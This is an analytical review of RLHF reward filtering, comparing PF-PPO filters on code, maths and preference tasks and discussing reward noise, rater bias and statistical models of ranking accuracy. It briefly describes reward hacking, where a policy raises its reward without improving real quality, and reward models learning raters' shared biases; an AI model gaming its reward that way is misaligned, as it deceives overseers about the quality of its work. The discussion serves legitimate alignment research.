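# Does filtering training samples by reward still help RLHF when the reward is human preference and not a correct answer?

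## Reward models, reward noise and filtering

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses in pairs, a second model (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to score any response, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well. Because the scores are often wrong, some versions of RLHF generate several responses to each prompt, score them all, and train only on those whose scores look dependable. Researchers have tested this kind of filtering mainly on code and maths, where a program can check the answers. It is less clear whether filtering also helps when quality is a matter of human preference.

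*Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) prints four answers to a prompt asking for a Python function that turns a fraction into a decimal string, with any repeating digits in parentheses, so that 1/3 becomes "0.(3)". Two of the answers are correct, but the reward model scored one high and the other low, apparently because the second crams several operations into one line and is harder to read. One wrong answer, which fails on any decimal without repeating digits, scored low. The other scored high, although it puts the bracket in the wrong place and returns "0(.3)". Running the functions on 1/3 and 1/2 is enough to separate the right answers from the wrong ones without using the reward model.

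Suppose someone has fallen out with a sister over money and asks what to do. The model writes five replies: a short practical one, a long warm one, one that asks a question back, one that takes the sister's side, and one that recommends a therapist. The reward model scores the therapist reply highest. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe a similar case in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers considered this a fault, but no test suite can confirm that. The only way to check the five scores is to ask more people, who may not agree.

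### How RLHF works

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model. Finally, they generate responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely.

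Bai and colleagues collected preference data by hiring crowdworkers to chat with a model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, the crowdworkers picked the better response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. A preferred response isn't necessarily good, because, as Lambert points out, both may be wrong and one just less so.

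To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) is the score of response A, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across all the pairs. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the data don't determine how scores on different prompts compare. Training therefore gives no basis for ranking a 2.0 on the fraction prompt above a 1.0 on the family quarrel.

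Researchers usually measure a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it scores the better of two responses higher. A reward model that Bai and colleagues trained reached 74% on responses from their initial language model, 70% on responses that an earlier reward model had already selected from a larger batch, and 67% on responses from models that had gone through RLHF. The better response was the one the crowdworker chose, and the researchers themselves agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so 100% accuracy was not achievable. The design of a filter also depends on whether the mistakes fall among high, middling or low scores, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

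For the final step, the standard algorithm in RLHF has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The "policy" is the language model in training. In each round it writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO subtracts a penalty for drift:

total reward = r(response) − β × log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting model)

The log term, averaged over many responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without improving the quality the reward is meant to measure. Its effect in practice varies. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and typically saw divergences below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

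PPO then compares the reward with the prediction of another network, the value function. The advantage is the reward minus this prediction. PPO makes the response's tokens (word fragments) more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also clips the update, so shifting a token's probability by more than a set fraction brings no further gain.

A value function is typically about as large as the language model itself, and it is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without one. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that project's own training run), and each response's advantage is its distance from the group's average:

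advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In GRPO, a group of responses with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 gets advantages of about 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training loss. *DeepSeekMath* notes that comparing responses within a group suits reward models well, because they are also trained on comparisons between responses to the same question.

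After division by the standard deviation, scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 produce the same five advantages as the widely spread set above. A group whose differences may be only noise therefore affects the policy as much as a group with a clearly best response. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division so that prompts with similar scores don't gain extra weight.

### Three sources of reward noise

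Reward noise is any difference between the reward model's score and the quality it is meant to measure. Measuring this noise requires a separate standard, the actual score, such as unit test results or the mean rating from a panel of people. Noise can come from random labelling errors, real disagreement between people, or a bias that many raters share.

Random labelling error is the least harmful kind of noise. In Bai and colleagues' harmlessness task, some crowdworkers at first had to provoke the model while also picking its least harmful response. This confused them, and some recorded the wrong choice. If such mistakes are equally likely to favour either response, they largely cancel out over thousands of pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted training labels at random and then tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. Accuracy was 80.4% with a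 quarter of the labels corrupted and 75.7% with half. It fell to 53.2%, close to chance, only when every label was random.

Real disagreement looks similar in the data but involves no mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the long warm reply about the sister and 40% prefer the short one. A reward model that fits this split perfectly will score the long reply 0.41 points higher, since sigmoid(0.41) is about 0.6. More labels would make the estimate of this gap more precise, but 40% of people would still prefer the short reply. A small gap in reward can therefore mean either that the reward model is unreliable on this pair or that it correctly reflects disagreement between people.

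Shared bias is reward error that follows some feature of the responses across many prompts. The crowdworkers often preferred responses that contained web addresses, even when the addresses did not work. Few of them checked, so their errors all favoured the same feature. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which covers biases caused by raters' working conditions, explains why this kind of error survives training. A reward model learns to predict raters' choices from the features of responses, so if raters reliably prefer a feature, the model learns to reward it. A larger dataset with the same bias does not correct this. Pairwise accuracy does not reveal the problem either when the test labels come from the same raters, because a reward model that favours dead links is scored as correct when it agrees with those labels.

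Published estimates of noise tend not to separate these sources. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 125,334 of 321,600 labels, or 39%, as noisy in HH-RLHF, the public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It also argues that noise is concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts, where people disagree more. Some of the flagged labels are presumably mistakes and others honest minority opinions, which call for different remedies. A bias that most raters share might not be counted as noise, since the biased labels would be consistent with one another.

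Preference-based tasks, where people's judgement settles what counts as good, don't necessarily have noisier rewards than verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer. Noise is how far the scores stray from the standard, wherever that standard comes from. Whether a model should help someone plan a bank robbery is a matter of judgement, but most people would give the same answer, and a reward model can learn it easily. In the label-corruption experiment, accuracy on safety pairs fell only from 88.5% to 87.8% when corruption rose from 25% to 50%, while accuracy on reasoning pairs fell from 72.2% to 61.9%. Rewards can also be noisy on verifiable tasks, as with the function that returns "0(.3)", which is wrong but still earned a high reward.

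A reward that checks final answers almost without error can still be a noisy measure of sound reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the language model Claude to judge the reasoning in 2,000 samples from a maths model. Among the responses with a correct final answer, 26% contained flawed reasoning, which a reward based only on the final answer would miss.

### What filters remove

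The most direct kind of filter discards some responses to a prompt and keeps others, usually based on how their rewards compare. Best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring response, while policy filtration (Zhang and colleagues) uses responses from several positions in the ranking. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) chooses the subset with the greatest variance in reward, and proves that it always consists of some number of the highest-scoring responses plus some number of the lowest. Filters can also use a second signal, as when Ye and colleagues score the individual steps of each solution and drop correct answers whose steps score poorly. Bradley-Terry training supports ranking responses to the same prompt, so filters that rely on such rankings can at least run on a preference reward without modification.

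Other filters discard a whole group of responses when the standard deviation of its rewards is zero. If every answer to a maths problem is right, or every answer is wrong, each reward equals the group mean and GRPO has nothing to learn from. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these "silent groups". DAPO, a training recipe for reasoning models, generates responses to more prompts than it needs and discards the silent groups. A preference reward model scores on a continuous scale and almost never produces exact ties, so this rule would remove very few groups. *RAGEN-2* (2026) instead ranks groups by reward variance and keeps the highest, which is easier to apply to preference rewards. Low variance would still be ambiguous for the five replies about the sister, because they might be equally good or the reward model might be unable to distinguish them.

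Filters can also select prompts by difficulty. *ReNCE* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, uses only prompts on which at least half of the model's current answers are wrong, and permanently drops a prompt once the model solves it more than 80% of the time. It therefore generates some responses that are never used in training. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by predicting each prompt's success rate before generating anything. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes another way to save computation, GRESO, which becomes more likely to skip a prompt the more times in a row that prompt has produced a silent group. A request for advice has no success rate, and average reward is not a reliable substitute. Preference training leaves the overall level of scores on each prompt arbitrary, so a low average need not mean the prompt is hard.

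Most of the dispute about preference rewards concerns filters that choose among responses to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the benefits of filtering extend to helpfulness and harmlessness, because responses that people find hard to judge should be hard for a reward model too, whatever the task. An opposing view is that filtering on a preference reward selects for shared bias, because the responses that score highest have the most of whatever feature raters wrongly favour. A third view, which builds on the argument of Xu and colleagues, is that filtering helps mainly by sharpening the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring responses rather than by removing noise.

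## How policy filtration works and what it gained on code and maths

All three views are interpretations of the same experiments. Zhang and Shen (2024) introduced the method as PF-PPO (policy filtration for PPO) in *Policy Filtration in RLHF to Fine-Tune LLM for Code Generation* and tested it on code. Zhang and colleagues then extended the work to maths and other tasks. They describe the work as mostly empirical and leave the theory for later, so the case for the method depends on their experimental results.

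### Where the reward model was reliable

The method grew out of a plot of reward against correctness. Zhang and Shen had a fine-tuned model write ten responses to each problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with test cases. A reward model scored all 1,640 responses. They then grouped responses with similar rewards and calculated the share of correct responses in each group. They repeated this ten times and plotted a line for each repetition. The lines agreed closely where the reward was above about 0.8, so a high reward meant much the same pass rate every time. The lines agreed less at moderate rewards.

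The researchers found the same pattern on four more datasets: MBPP and LeetCode for code, and Ape210K and CMATH for maths. They trained separate reward models for these and concluded that both high and low rewards are more reliable than moderate ones.

Some of the disagreement between the lines would appear even with a perfectly calibrated reward model. In a group of 50 responses, chance alone gives the measured pass rate a standard error of about 7 percentage points if the true pass rate is 50%, but only about 3 points if it is 95%. The plot therefore doesn't prove that the reward model makes more mistakes in the middle of its range. But a moderate reward is a poor guide for training either way, because a response from a group with a 50% pass rate is as likely to be wrong as right.

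### From rankings to training data

PF-PPO changes only how PPO collects its data. For each prompt, the policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm ranks them from highest to lowest. It then draws a response at random using a fixed list of weights, one for each rank, which give the probability of drawing the response at that rank. PPO trains on the drawn responses with its usual reward and KL penalty.

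Different weights give different filters. Zhang and Shen concentrated on three, shown here with the unfiltered case for comparison:

| Filter | Weights, from highest rank to lowest | With N = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/N for every response | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Best-of-N | 1 for the top response, 0 for the rest | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Best-random | 1/2 for the top response, 1/(2(N − 1)) for each of the rest | 0.5, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 |
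| Best-worst | 1/2 for the top response, 1/2 for the bottom one, 0 between | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 |

With five responses and no filter, each response makes up a fifth of the training data for its prompt. Best-random raises the top response's share to half and cuts each of the others to an eighth. Best-worst drops the middle three.

The weights depend only on rank, so nearly equal rewards get the same weights as widely spread ones. The original observation, however, was about the size of the reward. If all five rewards for a prompt fell in the unreliable middle of the range, best-worst would still train on the highest- and lowest-ranked responses, even though the plot gives no reason to trust their rewards.

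Zhang and Shen also tried following the observation more literally, keeping only responses whose rewards lie above or below a set threshold. On HumanEval, best-random scored 81.9% with thresholds and 82.9% with ranking, while best-worst scored 81.7% with thresholds and 82.4% with ranking. They suggest that ranking is less affected by differences in how a reward model's scores are spread. The gaps amount to one or two problems, so the evidence for ranking over thresholds is slight.

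Filtering also breaks PPO's assumption that responses appear in the training data about as often as the current policy would write them. A best-random filter with N = 5 makes the top response two and a half times as common as it should be. Correcting for this requires the probability of each response under the filtered process, which is hard to calculate, so PF-PPO treats the selected responses as if they had come straight from the policy. Zhang and Shen judged this approximation harmless because the filtered runs reached rewards at least as high as the unfiltered ones.

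Responses have to be ranked separately for each prompt, and not all code does this. The PF-PPO function in verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, gives the highest score a weight of 0.4 and every other score 0.1. That four-to-one ratio matches best-random with N = 5, but the function takes the highest score across the whole batch it receives. If a batch holds 128 prompts with five responses each, and no scores are tied, only one of the 640 responses gets the extra weight and the filter has almost no effect. The best-worst setting would fill the same batch with copies of just two responses, which might not be especially good or bad because scores on different prompts aren't comparable.

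### Choosing the weights

Training a policy with PPO is expensive, so Zhang and Shen wanted a way to compare filters beforehand. They chose R², the coefficient of determination, which measures how well a straight line in the reward predicts the actual score:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

An R² of 1 means every point lies on the line, and an R² of 0 means the line predicts no better than the average. To calculate R² for a filter, the researchers sampled responses from a policy and applied the filter. They then grouped the surviving responses by reward and treated each group as one point, given by its average reward and average actual score.

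On responses from the SFT policy (the model after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning), R² was 0.952 with best-worst, 0.922 with best-random, 0.886 without a filter and 0.454 with best-of-N. The order was the same on policies from the middle and end of an RLHF run. However, another table in the paper lists best-random's R² on the SFT policy as 0.841, which would be lower than with no filter.

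These figures look high for a reward model that makes frequent mistakes, but R² here is calculated on group averages. Suppose three groups of equal size have average rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and pass rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. The three points lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1, even though half the responses in the middle group and a fifth of those in the top group fail. R² calculated on individual responses would be only 0.24. A grouped R² of 0.95 therefore shows that average correctness rises steadily with reward, but we can infer little from it about how often the reward is wrong on the individual responses that PPO learns from.

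R² also depends on the range of rewards the filter leaves. Best-of-N keeps only the top of each ranking, so the remaining groups differ less in their actual scores, and the same scatter produces a lower R². Zhang and Shen report that filters with a higher R² generally perform better in the end, though they call R² an imperfect guide.

### Results on code

Zhang and Shen fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 130,000 coding examples. For the reward model, they generated five responses to each of 7,000 prompts and paired the two whose text differed most. They then ran PPO on 3,000 prompts and tested the resulting policies on HumanEval and the 378 problems of MBPP, another set of Python tasks.

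They built a harder benchmark from 160 LeetCode contest problems, each with 100 test cases, and trained separately for it on 1,000 other LeetCode problems. All scores are pass@1, the percentage of problems a model solves in one attempt.

The researchers ran two unfiltered versions of PPO to separate the effect of filtering from that of generating more responses per prompt. PPO-S generates one response per prompt, while PPO-M generates five and trains on all of them. The table also includes BOND, the strongest of the other methods they tried. It trains a policy to imitate the best of several responses without using PPO.

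| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT policy | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| BOND | 80.8 | 75.2 | 30.0 |
| PPO-S | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO-M | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-of-N | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

Best-of-N lost most of PPO's gains. On LeetCode, it scored less than two points above the SFT policy, while PPO-S scored ten points above it. Zhang and Shen attribute this to reinforcement learning's need for bad examples as well as good ones, an idea that the contrast view takes much further.

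The other two filters, best-random and best-worst, beat both versions of PPO on every benchmark, but much of their lead over PPO-S comes from generating several responses, which PPO-M does without filtering. Moving from PPO-S to PPO-M added 2.1 points on HumanEval, 1.2 on MBPP and 4.6 on LeetCode. In the same order, best-random filtering added another 2.7, 0.9 and 3.2 points to the PPO-M scores, and best-worst added 2.2, 1.2 and 0.6.

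The published percentages can make the effect of filtering look larger or smaller than this. Zhang and colleagues' abstract gives improvements of 7.9% on HumanEval and 10.0% on LeetCode. Both are relative gains, and neither uses PPO-M as the baseline. The HumanEval figure matches best-random's lead over Magicoder, a published model of similar size that scored 76.8, and the LeetCode figure matches best-random's lead over BOND. Relative to PPO-M, the gains are 3.4% on HumanEval and 10.7% on LeetCode.

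Best-random filtering gained about four of the 164 problems on HumanEval and about five of the 160 on LeetCode. Best-worst gained about one problem on LeetCode. These counts are approximate because several of the published scores don't correspond to a whole number of problems. The paper also lists PPO-M's HumanEval score as 80.2 in one table and 80.8 in another. With the higher score, the gain from best-random drops to between three and four problems.

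Differences this small can arise by chance. If two equally good models got different results on 16 HumanEval problems, one of them would still lead by at least four problems about 45% of the time. Training adds further variation, because two runs of the same method with different random seeds produce different policies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that with a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs, confirming a 3-point gain takes about 44 runs of each method, and confirming a 2-point gain takes about 99. Zhang and Shen give a single score for each method on each benchmark and don't report the spread between runs, which may have been much smaller than 5 points.

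For each method, they also chose the checkpoint that scored highest on the evaluation set out of five epochs. If the five checkpoints were equally good and their scores differed only through independent noise, the highest would exceed the average by about 1.2 standard deviations. Every method in the table gets this advantage, but it is larger for methods whose scores fluctuate more. A fairer procedure would choose the checkpoint on one set of problems and report its score on another.

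Best-random and best-worst each beat PPO-M on all three benchmarks, and this consistency counts in favour of filtering. The six comparisons are not independent, however, because both filters share the PPO-M baseline and because HumanEval and MBPP share their training data. Filtering probably helped on code, but these experiments can't show precisely how much.

### Did the gain come from avoiding unreliable rewards?

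Zhang and Shen attribute the gain to filtering out reward noise and offer two pieces of evidence. The first is a comparison of training curves on HumanEval, where PF-PPO reached about the same reward as PPO-M but its policy solved more problems. This is what one would expect if the filter had steered training away from responses with misleading scores. If filtering had only made PPO better at raising the reward, PF-PPO should have reached a higher reward.

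Their other evidence comes from LeetCode. They found the reward model less accurate there, because it compares two responses poorly when both contain errors, and they argue that this is why filtering helped more on LeetCode. The scores support this only for best-random, which added 3.2 points to PPO-M on LeetCode and 2.7 on HumanEval. Best-worst added less on LeetCode than on HumanEval, although it drops the middle of the ranking more strictly than best-random. If noise alone explained the gains, both filters should have added more on LeetCode than on HumanEval.

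Filtering may also have changed the style of the code. Zhang and Shen compared answers from PF-PPO and PPO-S and found that PF-PPO tended to produce shorter and more standard solutions. In their printed example, which asks for the "safe" nodes in a graph, PF-PPO used a depth-first search and PPO-S used a topological sort. They judged both answers correct but found the first easier to read. Since the reward model also marked down the correct but hard-to-read fraction function, the policy may have learned to write readable code partly because readable code gets higher rewards. This side effect is welcome for code, and the unit tests show that correctness did not suffer, but the same comparison would be much harder to interpret on a task without tests.

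### Computing cost

PF-PPO needs less computation than the two unfiltered versions, PPO-S and PPO-M, but only when updating the policy and the value function. All three generate and score the same number of responses per iteration. PPO-M and PF-PPO generate five responses to each prompt, while PPO-S generates one response to each of five times as many prompts. PF-PPO then uses an average of two of the five responses for the updates.

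With 3,000 prompts, each method generates and scores 15,000 responses per iteration. The researchers trained on each selected response about three times, so PPO-M makes about 45,000 training passes through the policy and PF-PPO makes about 18,000, or 60% fewer. The saving in total compute is smaller because filtering doesn't reduce the compute spent generating responses, which is a large part of the total. PF-PPO matched or beat PPO-M with fewer updates, so extra training can't explain its lead.

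### Results on maths

For maths, Zhang and colleagues compared PF-PPO with PPO-S under three types of reward: a learned reward model, an oracle that checks the final answer against the known one, and a combination of the two. PF-PPO did better than PPO-S with the learned reward, as expected from the noise explanation, and also with the oracle.

That explanation does not fit the oracle result well. The oracle marks each answer right or wrong, so there are no moderate scores to avoid, and a filter has little noise to remove apart from correct answers reached by flawed reasoning. Something else must account for most of the improvement.

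Generating several responses per prompt may explain the gain on maths. PF-PPO does this and PPO-S doesn't, and the maths experiments had no PPO-M baseline to separate its effect from that of filtering. On code, generating several responses added between 1.2 and 4.6 points without any filtering. We therefore can't tell from the maths results whether filtering contributed anything.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the filter's effect in *GEOALIGN*, where they used best-random and best-worst as baselines for their own method. They trained two Qwen3 models on about 17,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Their unfiltered baseline was GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, so it already benefited from having several responses. They averaged accuracy over six maths benchmarks and the last five evaluations of each run, which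 avoids picking the best checkpoint.

Both filters did slightly worse than no filter. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, unfiltered GRPO scored 39.8%, best-random 38.3% and best-worst 38.8%. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 54.8%, 54.4% and 53.0%. When the researchers repeated the first 100 training steps of unfiltered GRPO on the smaller model with three seeds, the standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.15 points. If the full runs were similarly stable, most of these deficits are too large to be chance, although the 0.4-point gap for best-random on the larger model might be. The test used different models, and GRPO instead of PPO, so it doesn't contradict the code results, but it suggests that filtering helps little when the reward is accurate and the policy already trains on many responses per prompt.

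Zhou and colleagues then added noise by flipping 5% of the rewards for the smaller model, so that some wrong answers counted as right and some right answers as wrong. Unfiltered GRPO fell by 2.8 points to 37.0%. Best-random fell by only 1.1 points to 37.2%, marginally ahead of unfiltered GRPO, while best-worst fell by 3.7 points to 35.1%.

The weights suggest why the two filters reacted differently. Suppose all 16 answers to an easy problem are correct and one reward is flipped to 0. That answer now ranks last. Best-worst draws it half the time and trains the policy to avoid a correct solution, whereas best-random draws it one time in 30. The opposite mistake affects both filters. If all 16 answers are wrong and one is marked correct, that answer ranks first and either filter draws it half the time. Favouring the ends of the ranking protects against noise only when most errors lie in the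 middle, and random flips put them at the top and bottom.

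## The case that filtering carries over to helpfulness and safety

Zhang and colleagues explain their conjecture about helpfulness and harmlessness in an appendix, by analogy with code. A response that matches a known answer or contains an obvious error is easy to evaluate, but one that tries a novel approach is hard. They expect people and reward models to struggle with the same responses on other tasks, but give no measurements for helpfulness or harmlessness.

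The argument needs three premises. First, every task has clear cases and unclear ones, whether the judge is a test suite or a person. Second, a reward model gives the clear cases high or low scores and the unclear ones moderate scores. Third, the unclear cases account for most of the wrong or uninformative rewards, so dropping them raises the share of correct signal in the training data. None of these premises requires a program that can check answers. If one of the five replies about the sister had insulted the user, nearly every rater would have put it last, and a reward model could learn to do the same. Raters would find it much harder to choose between the therapist reply and the one that asks a question back.

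### Clear cases and close calls

Reward models do find it harder to separate responses that people find hard to separate. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, gives reward model accuracy according to how much better raters thought the preferred response was:

| Raters' verdict on the preferred response | Safety reward model, safety pairs | Helpfulness reward model, helpfulness pairs |
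|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

Some of this decline comes from the labels, not the reward models. Unsure raters choose nearly at random, and no reward model can predict a random choice. Meta's raters agreed with each other less when the two responses were similar. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side again in 74% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better", though the sample was small enough that the difference could be due to chance. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that when several annotators agreed on the better response, one further annotator sided with them more often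 the stronger their preference was.

Responses that raters find hard to tell apart should also get similar rewards. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that raters who see no difference, but have to choose, pick at random. The labels on such pairs then split evenly, and Bradley-Terry training pushes the two scores together.

A filter uses only the rewards, so it needs a wide gap in reward to mean that the two replies are probably ranked correctly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their reward gaps for each pair of replies. When a user asked for a singer's home address, a refusal scored 9.16 points higher than a reply that supplied one. When another user wanted a running routine, both replies asked what kind, and their scores differed by 0.0027 points.

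They then sorted a separate set of pairs by this gap and compared the human labels with GPT-4's choices. The two agreed on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models scored the human choice furthest above the other response, and on 54.4% of pairs with a gap near zero. Agreement fell to 16.4% where the reward models scored the human choice furthest below the other response. Judged by GPT-4's choices, the reward models were usually right when the gap was large in either direction and little better than chance when it was near zero.

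Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found much the same on 512 HH-RLHF pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 83% of the pairs in the fifth with the widest gaps, but on fewer than half in the fifth with the narrowest. They also trained new reward models on wide-gap pairs only. With a Llama 2 model and the 60% of pairs with the widest gaps, the resulting policy's win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 74% to 86% on helpfulness and from 86% to 93% on harmlessness. This cut-off was the best of several, but random subsets brought no comparable gain.

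*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small model to label preference pairs for a larger one. Keeping only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence raised the larger model's accuracy, as the paper measures it, from 67.4% to 72.3% on harmlessness and from 66.8% to 70.1% on helpfulness. Ye and colleagues list several other RLHF methods that filter preference pairs by reward gap.

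This evidence is indirect for two reasons. Most of these filters choose pairs from a dataset, whereas policy filtration chooses among new responses from a policy that is being trained to score well. GPT-4 may also share some of the reward models' biases, which would make its agreement with them weaker evidence of what people want.

A response that people find easy to judge can still be hard for a reward model. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, paired prompts that had similar wording but different answers, such as questions about the primary colours in subtractive and in additive colour models. Reward models had to score the answer that belonged to a prompt above the answer to the other prompt. They did so 53.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for people. This test is harsher than ordinary filtering, where every response was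 at least written for the prompt it is scored on.

### What filtering does to random error

There is also a statistical argument for filtering, which doesn't require the reward model to be more accurate at the extremes. Suppose that each response to a prompt has a true quality q and a reward r. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let them be jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then

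q = ρ × r + √(1 − ρ²) × e

where e is a standard normal error that is independent of the reward and of the errors on the other responses. If two responses have rewards d standard deviations apart, the difference in their quality has mean ρ × d and standard deviation √(2(1 − ρ²)). The higher-scoring response is therefore really better with probability

Φ(ρ × d / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With ρ = 0.7, this is 64% for a gap of half a standard deviation and 98% for a gap of three.

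For two responses drawn at random, averaging over all possible gaps gives

P(correct order) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

With ρ = 0.7, the order of a random pair is right 75% of the time (0.5 + arcsin(0.7)/π ≈ 0.75). The average gap between the best and worst of five responses is 2.33 standard deviations, against 1.13 for a random pair. Putting 2.33 into the earlier formula gives 95%. But the gap varies from prompt to prompt, and narrow gaps lower the probability more than wide ones raise it, so the average over the full distribution of gaps is 92%.

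| Correlation ρ | Two random responses | Best of five and a random other | Best and worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 54% | 57% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 80% | 92% |

On this model, filtering also helps with noisier tasks, but less than it does with a good reward model. A correlation (ρ) of 0.4 gives about the accuracy that Meta's helpfulness reward model had on its own test set (63.2%), and taking the best and worst of five responses would raise that to 76%. Selecting the extremes removes about two-thirds of the ordering errors when ρ is 0.7 but only a third when ρ is 0.4, and almost none as ρ approaches zero.

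In this model, the error has the same spread at every level of reward, so a moderate reward is as accurate as an extreme one. Filtering helps only because it compares responses whose rewards are far apart. The calculation therefore supports filtering whether or not the pattern in the HumanEval plot also holds for helpfulness, and it provides no evidence that the pattern does hold.

The calculation also predicts a wide advantage for best-worst over best-random, but training results don't show one. Best-random did better on two of the three code benchmarks. On HH-RLHF, Zhou and colleagues found that best-random beat unfiltered GRPO, while best-worst roughly matched it. PPO and GRPO don't train on isolated pairs, so the share of correctly ordered pairs is only a rough guide to how well a policy will learn.

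This argument depends most on the assumption that errors are independent. If they follow a feature such as length, the share of correctly ordered pairs may be just as high, but the mistakes all push the policy in the same direction instead of cancelling out over many prompts.

### The same selection on real preferences

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) applied the best-and-worst selection to human preference data, but to train a reward model rather than a policy. They generated 64 responses to each prompt, picked the best and worst with an existing preference model, and added that pair to the training data for a new reward model.

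On summaries of Reddit posts, the reward model matched 70.9% of held-out human labels before any new pairs were added. Adding random pairs labelled by the existing model lowered this to 70.2%, and pairing the best response with a random one lowered it to 69.5%. Pairing the best with the worst raised it to 72.5%. GPT-4 agreed with the labels on best-worst pairs more often as the number of responses grew, as the normal model predicts. The gains were smaller where the existing model was less accurate, as on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

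They back this with a theorem. Suppose the existing model's estimate of the probability that raters prefer one response to another is never off by more than ε. Then, as the number of responses grows without limit, raters prefer the selected best to the selected worst with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 80% when ε = 0.1. One ε allows for the model overestimating the preference in the pair it selects, and the other for underestimating it in the pair on which raters agree most.

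The last step of the proof assumes that raters all agree on that clearest pair. This is reasonable when the policy can produce both a sound answer and gibberish for a prompt. But if raters split 70 to 30 on the clearest pair the policy can produce, the same argument guarantees only 70% − 2ε, which is 50% when ε = 0.1.

### When raters disagree

The normal model rests on a similar assumption, that each response has one true quality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) traces this assumption through RLHF as a whole. The standard method is based on the assumptions that each person has a preference, that the rating task captures it, and that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers a true signal. The paper argues that how well these assumptions hold depends on the task, the content and the rater.

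Suppose half of all raters prefer the long, warm reply about the sister and half prefer the short, practical one. If quality means the average rating, the two replies are tied and neither order is correct. Half the raters would disagree with either order, with or without filtering.

When raters partly disagree, filtering helps less, but it still helps. Suppose the reward correlates at 0.7 with the average rating, and the average rating correlates at 0.57 with one rater's view. If the reward's errors are unrelated to that rater's tastes, the reward correlates with the rater's view at 0.7 × 0.57, or about 0.4. Filtering then raises the share of pairs in the order this rater would choose from 63% to 76%, while the share that matches the average rating rises from 75% to 92%.

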